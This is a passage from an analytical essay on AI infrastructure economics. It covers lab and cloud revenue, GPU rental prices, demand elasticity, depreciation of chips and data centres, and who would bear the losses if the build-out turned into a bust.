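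Labs provide a large part of this revenue. Zitron (2026) calculates in *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* that OpenAI accounted for $24.1 billion of Microsoft's roughly $34 billion in AI revenue in the year to June 2026, and for about $10 billion of Microsoft's total revenue in the following quarter. Zitron is a persistent critic of the industry, but he bases these numbers on company disclosures and Bloomberg's reporting. If all $10 billion went to Azure, it would be 30% of Azure's revenue that quarter. Microsoft is an extreme case because OpenAI has been its partner for years. Microsoft's other customers bought only about $10 billion of AI services in a year when it spent about $115 billion on capex.

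A lab's computing bill is final demand only to the extent that its own customers cover it. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, a Fortune report on its November filing. Its customers therefore covered about 97% of its operating costs, but some of them are start-ups that are themselves spending investors' money. Most of the payments that Anthropic has promised its suppliers come after that quarter, and its quarterly growth had slowed from about 144% to about 47%.

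Much less is known about OpenAI. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January that its annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed some internal revenue targets, and The Information noted in April that this had pushed down the shares of Oracle and CoreWeave. By autumn, OpenAI's bill at Microsoft alone had reached an annual rate of $40 billion. Unless OpenAI's revenue had at least doubled since the end of 2025, investors were paying part of that bill.

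Adding AI labs' revenue to cloud providers' revenue counts some money twice. If a law firm pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic spends $70 of it at Google, the two companies report $170 of revenue from $100 of final demand. Google would report the same $70 if the money came from Anthropic's investors rather than a customer.

Some final demand never appears as AI revenue. Meta uses its chips mainly to choose which posts and advertisements to show, and its revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion in the quarter. Advertisers paid for the increase, but nobody outside Meta can tell how much of it came from AI.

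### What full use says about 2028

In a shortage, every GPU is in use by definition. If owners have 100 GPUs to rent, all of them are busy whether customers want 101 or 430, which is roughly the multiple implied by Baker's estimate of Nvidia's unmet demand. So you can't tell from utilisation whether a market is close to oversupply or years away from it. If customers want 101 GPUs, a 2% increase in supply is enough to leave chips idle.

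Contract prices are more informative because customers who sign for two years have to think about the second year. According to Silicon Data's figures in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, the B200's spot rent was 28% higher in November than in May, while rents rose by 22% on 12-month contracts and 14% on 24-month ones. If all three rents had been $100 in May, a two-year contract at $114 would be equivalent to paying $122 in the first year and $106 in the second. Customers were paying 22% more for computing until late 2027 but only about 6% more for the year after, so they seemed to expect most of the shortage to ease by 2028. This evidence is rough because the three rents weren't actually equal in May and owners often give discounts for long commitments.

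Much of the capacity that companies are paying for now will arrive in 2027 and 2028. Andy Jassy expects most of Amazon's 2026 spending on AWS to start earning money in those years, and says that customers have committed to a substantial share of it, according to Particle News. Insider Monkey's *AWS Plans 2 Million More NVIDIA GPUs* reports that AWS also plans to install two million more Nvidia GPUs over the same period. Wallstreetcn cites an estimate that Amazon has 13.9 gigawatts of data centres running in the United States and another 44 in development. If Amazon finished all 44 by the end of 2030, its capacity would grow by about 43% a year, slightly faster than AWS's revenue is growing now.

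In 2023 AWS managers promised Jassy that they would be past the capacity shortage before 2027, but they now expect demand to exceed capacity throughout that year. Even well-informed buyers can badly misjudge demand four years ahead, and next time they could overestimate it.

### Cheaper answers and the demand for chips

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find more uses for cheaper power. Whether AI follows the same pattern depends on the price elasticity of demand. Suppose a lab cuts the computing needed for each token by two-thirds and lowers the price by the same proportion. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 5.2 times as many tokens and the lab needs 73% more computing. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy 1.7 times as many and the lab needs 42% less.

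Investors expected the second outcome in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a model that matched leading American ones at a reported fraction of their training cost. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Hyperscalers then raised their capital spending, and the clouds grew faster. Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, processed nearly 17 times as many tokens in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, while its Fortune 500 customers spent nearly seven times as much. The two figures cover different groups of customers, but they suggest that use grew much faster than prices fell.

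More recent data point to a weaker response to lower prices. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price of a token fell 39% between October and November and that spending rose only 8%, after rising 40% the month before. If customers bought more only because of the lower price, the elasticity would be about 1.2. It is probably lower, because use was growing anyway. Part of the fall in the average price may have come from customers switching to cheaper models, rather than from labs cutting prices.

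The effect on chips depends on why tokens became cheaper. If each token needed 39% less computing, total computing rose by about 9% in the month. If labs accepted lower margins instead, it rose by 79%. GPU rents went up in November, so demand for computing was still growing faster than supply. According to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a machine-written summary of Nvidia's November earnings call, Colette Kress said the cost of a token had fallen by almost 60% since May while cloud providers ran at full load. Nvidia sells the chips, so it has an interest in reporting strong demand.

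Efficiency could still improve a lot. Reflection AI says its Beam model needs a third to a quarter of the computing that many comparable models use to answer a question. xAI gets 11% of its chips' theoretical computing power. Raising that to 44%, about what Google and Meta reportedly achieve, would quadruple its useful computing without any new chips. This extra supply could arrive faster than demand for it, because a lab can install better software across its fleet in weeks, while customers may need months to find new uses for cheaper tokens.

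## How long the assets last and what a bust would leave

Each improvement in chips or software makes older chips less valuable, because customers can get the same work done more cheaply elsewhere. How fast their value falls determines the owners' real profit and how much a new owner could salvage after a bust.

### Depreciation and useful life

A company that buys servers spreads the expense over their useful life, the period for which it expects to use them. Each year's share is called depreciation. Managers estimate the useful life, and an auditor checks the estimate.

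Depreciating chips that cost $100 billion adds $16.7 billion a year to expenses over six years, or $33.3 billion a year over three. If the chips bring in $40 billion a year after running costs, their owner reports an annual profit of $23.3 billion on the six-year schedule and $6.7 billion on the three-year one. If the chips stop earning after three years, the total profit is $20 billion. An owner using the six-year schedule will already have reported $70 billion in profit and will have to write off the remaining $50 billion of the chips' cost.

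A company pays for its chips when it buys them, so the useful life it picks for depreciation doesn't affect its free cash flow.

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft lengthened the official useful lives of their servers from three or four years to six in the first half of the 2020s, according to theCUBE Research. Since then the hyperscalers have moved in different directions. The table combines their latest changes with the server lives that *Hyperscaler AI Capex*, a blog analysis, collected from annual reports.

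| Company | Servers | Buildings | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 years for some, 6 for others | Up to 40 years | Cut some servers from 6 years to 5 in January 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | – | Lengthened in 2025 |
| Microsoft | 6 years | 5–15 years | Lengthened data-centre lives in July 2026 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | 25–30 years | – |

PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) reports the Microsoft change, and the building lifespans in the table may predate the change.

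Amazon's cut to the useful life of its equipment added $1.4 billion to its depreciation in 2025 and reduced its net income by $1.0 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. The company also retired some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. Behind the Balance Sheet reports that Amazon attributed both decisions to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. Meta's change lowered its depreciation by $2.29 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and raised its net income by $1.96 billion, according to Hudson Labs. Both companies may be right, because Amazon's customers can switch to a newer chip whenever they like, whereas Meta decides when to retire its old ones.

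### Burry's criticism and the replies

Michael Burry, the investor whose bet against US mortgages featured in *The Big Short*, has called the longer depreciation lives "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) reports his estimate that the industry will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. That is about $59 billion a year, a tenth of the operating cash flow of the five biggest spenders in 2025. According to the National Law Review, Burry points out that Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months, and he thinks companies actually replace their hardware every two or three years.

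Sceptics can point to Bitcoin mining, where computers had an estimated economic life of 16 months but miners' accounts spread their cost over five years (DSHR's Blog, 2025). However, the Bitcoin network issues a fixed number of new coins regardless of how many computers compete for them, so every faster machine reduces what the older ones earn. Sales of AI computing can grow, which leaves room for both old and new chips.

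Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates counts a chip as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running costs and cost of capital. By that test, he argues, AI hardware lasts much less than the five or six years companies assume in their accounts (Fortune, 2026). This test is a good way to judge whether the chip was worth buying. But an owner who already has the chip should keep running it as long as the rent exceeds the running costs, so a bad investment can still have a long working life.

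Nvidia replies that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because that is how long the chips have proved useful. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, found that cloud companies have retired Nvidia's older data-centre GPUs seven to nine years after launch, for reasons other than chip failure. At a US supercomputing centre, engineers replaced four of 448 A100s over 895 days and two of 608 H100s over 146 days. The yearly replacement rates were 0.36% for the A100 and 0.82% for the H100, though the H100 rate rests on only two failures.

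Data from Meta give a much higher failure rate of 9% a year. When the company trained a model on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs or their memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days. Zeoli points out that engineers could fix most of these by restarting the job, so they are weak evidence of how long a chip lasts.

Zeoli still thinks the accounts overstate profits, because chips earn most of their money early while companies charge the same depreciation every year. The table shows an H100 that cost $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network, and that customers rented 70% of the time.

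| Year | Cash earned after running costs | Equal yearly depreciation | Front-loaded depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $6,667 | $11,400 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $6,667 | $9,500 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $6,667 | $7,600 |
| 4–6 (projected) | About $12,000 a year | $6,667 | $5,700, falling to $1,900 |

In a fleet that grows by 50% a year, 61% of the chips are no more than two years old. Depreciation, charged in equal yearly amounts, then equals 31% of the cash the fleet earns. If the company stopped expanding, that share would rise to 40%, and its profit margin would fall by nine percentage points even if no chips failed. This is a stronger version of Burry's complaint because it holds even if six years is the right useful life for the chips.

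The H100 in the table also benefited from a shortage. One-year contracts for H100s fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025. At that price and with the same running costs, the chip would earn about $8,000 a year and take five years to repay $40,000, with nothing left for interest or profit.

Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, isn't persuaded that the useful lives are unreasonable and puts more of the blame on US accounting rules. Those rules don't require companies to depreciate the parts of an asset separately, even if some wear out sooner. When companies change an estimate, they adjust only future years. If the owner of the $100 billion of chips decided after two years that they would last four years instead of six, it would charge $33.3 billion in each of the last two years. It would have charged $25 billion a year if it had assumed four years from the start, but it wouldn't correct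 the profits it had already reported.

US accounting rules also delay write-downs. A company has to write equipment down only if the total cash it expects from the equipment, before discounting, is less than the equipment's book value (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). For example, a company might have chips with a book value of $20,000 that it expects to earn $7,000 a year for three more years. The total is $21,000, so the company doesn't write the chips down, although at a 10% discount rate that income is worth only about $17,400 today. The absence of write-downs is therefore weak evidence that the chips have kept their value.

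### What older chips earn in 2026

Older chips are earning more than the sceptics predicted. Nvidia's A100 rented for $4.10 an hour on Amazon in 2020 and now rents for between $1.02 and $1.58 across the market. Zeoli estimates that running one costs about $0.40 an hour, so the rent is still about three times the running cost. In August the neocloud CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that lasts until 2029.

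Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that customers were renting 90% of the A100s on offer in September, up from 74% in March, and that the spot rent rose 20%. Ornn, which sells data on computing prices, argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can keep older chips such as the A100 useful, though it hasn't established that they caused these increases. The A100 produced text more cheaply than the H100 on one such model, but the two measurements came from different set-ups.

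The rise in rents doesn't extend to the oldest chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks advertised rents at 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Some of the change may reflect differences in which chips the providers were advertising in those two months.

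Baker expects GPUs to last 10 or 15 years. In The Transcript Desk's interview, he suggested that specialised chips, such as those from Cerebras, could generate answers, which depends on fast memory, while old Nvidia GPUs process prompts. His firm has invested in Cerebras. The idea would work only if operators found it worthwhile to keep power and space for the old chips.

Whether owners replace old chips that still work depends on whether power or new chips are scarce. Suppose a hall with one megawatt of power can hold 1,000 old GPUs that rent for $1.25 an hour or 500 new ones that rent for $6. Replacing the old chips would raise revenue from $1,250 to $3,000 an hour, or by about $15 million a year. At $50,000 each, the new chips would cost $25 million and pay for themselves in about 20 months, so the owner should scrap the old ones. If the owner can't get new chips, the old ones stay in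 use.

In 2026 both chips and power are scarce. Colette Kress of Nvidia said in August that chip supply would be tight until at least January 2028. TSMC's next fabs begin to open in 2028. Morgan Stanley expects data-centre developers to add 68 gigawatts of capacity that year, against demand for 86. If chips become plentiful while power stays short, owners will have good reason to replace older GPUs with more efficient ones, so today's rents are a poor guide to what the older chips will earn in 2028.

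Ornn's estimates of long-term rents imply a steep fall for newer chips. For the Blackwell B200, the implied rent in the fourth and fifth years of a contract is 31% of the current one-month price. At 31% of October's spot rent of $6.01 an hour, an owner would receive $1.86, which is less than the $2.40 needed to cover the full cost of a new Blackwell GPU but far more than the cost of running one. Owners could still do well overall if they earned enough in the first three years.

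### What the money buys

The chips are the shortest-lived part of the build-out and the most expensive. The table applies the cost shares of Van Nieuwerburgh's model campus.

| Asset | Share of campus cost | Expected life | Possible use after a bust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs, servers and networking | 68% | 5–6 years in the accounts, 7–9 before clouds retire GPUs | Cheap computing for a few years |
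| Buildings and cooling | 27% | 15–20 years at Microsoft, up to 40 in Amazon's accounts | Another computing company, perhaps after a refit |
| Extra power infrastructure | 5% | 15–20 years at Microsoft, often longer for grid lines | Other electricity users nearby |
| Fabs | Included in chip prices | About 5 years for tools in the accounts, but decades of use | Chips for phones, cars and computers |

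If the chips are written off over six years and everything else over 20, the campus would keep 22% of its original value on the books after six years. A railway line written off over 40 years, the low end of Brightman's range for track, would keep 85%.

Canals and railways also needed boats, locomotives and wagons, but the routes lasted. Some of Britain's eighteenth-century canals still carried freight in the mid-twentieth century, and trains still run on many of the lines built in the 1840s. Telecom carriers replaced their electronics several times while keeping the same trenches. The trench was the expensive part of a fibre route, whereas the expensive part of a data centre is the computing equipment, which the owner has to keep replacing.

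### Who would bear the losses

In a bust, the hyperscalers' shareholders would bear the losses on most of the companies' spending. The companies can absorb large write-downs and keep operating, although a weaker share price would make it harder for them to fund anything else.

Lenders are at greater risk when a loan outlasts the chips behind it. If a company borrows $40,000 to buy a $50,000 GPU and repays it evenly over four years, it owes $10,000 after three years. With an eight-year loan, it would still owe $25,000. If the company then fails and the GPU sells for $15,000, the four-year lender is repaid in full and the eight-year lender loses $10,000. A longer loan makes default less likely at first because the yearly payments are smaller, but the lender loses more if the company does default.

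Most loans against GPUs last three to five years, and Nvidia wants lenders to offer longer terms. In October Huang said its chips stay productive for seven or eight years, compared with the four that most lenders assume, and called them the lowest-risk asset of all (Blake, 2026, *Nvidia AI Chips Pitched as Collateral in SpaceX Debt Deal*). Nvidia hopes lenders will treat chips like aircraft, which airlines lease for years and owners can easily place with another customer.

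*Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026), a Reuters article in Gulf Times, reports that some bankers wanted stronger guarantees than Nvidia had first offered, which in some deals covered no more than 25% of the chips' residual value. Others wanted a customer with a strong credit rating to commit to paying rent. Stronger guarantees would move the risk from lenders to Nvidia's shareholders, while a rent commitment would move it to the customer's shareholders.

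Taking over a borrower's chips can be harder for a lender than selling an aircraft. If xAI defaults, its lenders can seize its Colossus cluster and rent out the 200,000 GPUs (McNulty, 2026, *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*). But the cluster's value depends on the engineers who know how to run it, and they might leave. Meta's training run had 419 unplanned stoppages of all kinds in 54 days, about one every three hours.

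Landlords risk owning buildings that outlast their tenants' need for them. If a hyperscaler uses an exit clause after five years, the landlord still has to repay its loan on the building. A new tenant may not want the building, because the latest chips can need different power and cooling.

Utilities build substations and lines that may serve one large customer. If a utility spends $500 million on them and plans to recover it evenly over 30 years, a data centre that closes after five years leaves $417 million unpaid. Spread across a million households, that's $417 each before interest. The utility could protect households by making the data centre pay for the connection even if it closes, but it would recover little if the developer went bankrupt without having posted security.

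In *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, MacCarthy (2026) thinks regulators generally know how to shield households from these costs but can do little to prevent the glut itself. Some developers have asked several utilities to power the same project, much as chip buyers place duplicate orders. Utilities have begun to remove these "phantom" projects from their waiting lists by setting stricter requirements.

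### Whether AI would leave useful infrastructure

The best argument that a bust would be useful is that it would make computing very cheap. A new owner who bought a one-year-old Blackwell GPU and its share of the building for a tenth of their original cost, and ran the chip for four more years, would need to charge only about 50 cents an hour instead of $2.40. That discount is plausible, since Tyco's undersea cables sold for about 4% of their cost.

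Cheap chips would be useful only while they could still compete with newer ones, however. Telecom carriers could leave fibre in the ground for a decade and light it when customers arrived, but a GPU loses value even in storage because newer chips keep improving. A chip installed in 2028 at the start of a two-year glut would have several useful years left when the glut ended, but it would be obsolete before demand recovered if the glut lasted as long as the fibre surplus did.

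Electricity is a more durable benefit. Thompson argues on Stratechery that bankruptcies could be especially valuable if they wiped out the construction cost of solar or nuclear plants, which are cheap to run once built. But data-centre developers often choose remote sites, and a plant in West Texas would help a distant city only if the grid had enough lines to carry its power.

Fabs are also likely to survive a bust, probably without their owners going bankrupt. TSMC has far more cash than it needs to withstand a bad year, so no one is likely to buy its fabs at a fraction of their cost. If AI orders collapsed, TSMC would have to cut wafer prices to keep its fabs full, and makers of phones, cars and computers would get cheaper chips at the expense of TSMC's shareholders.
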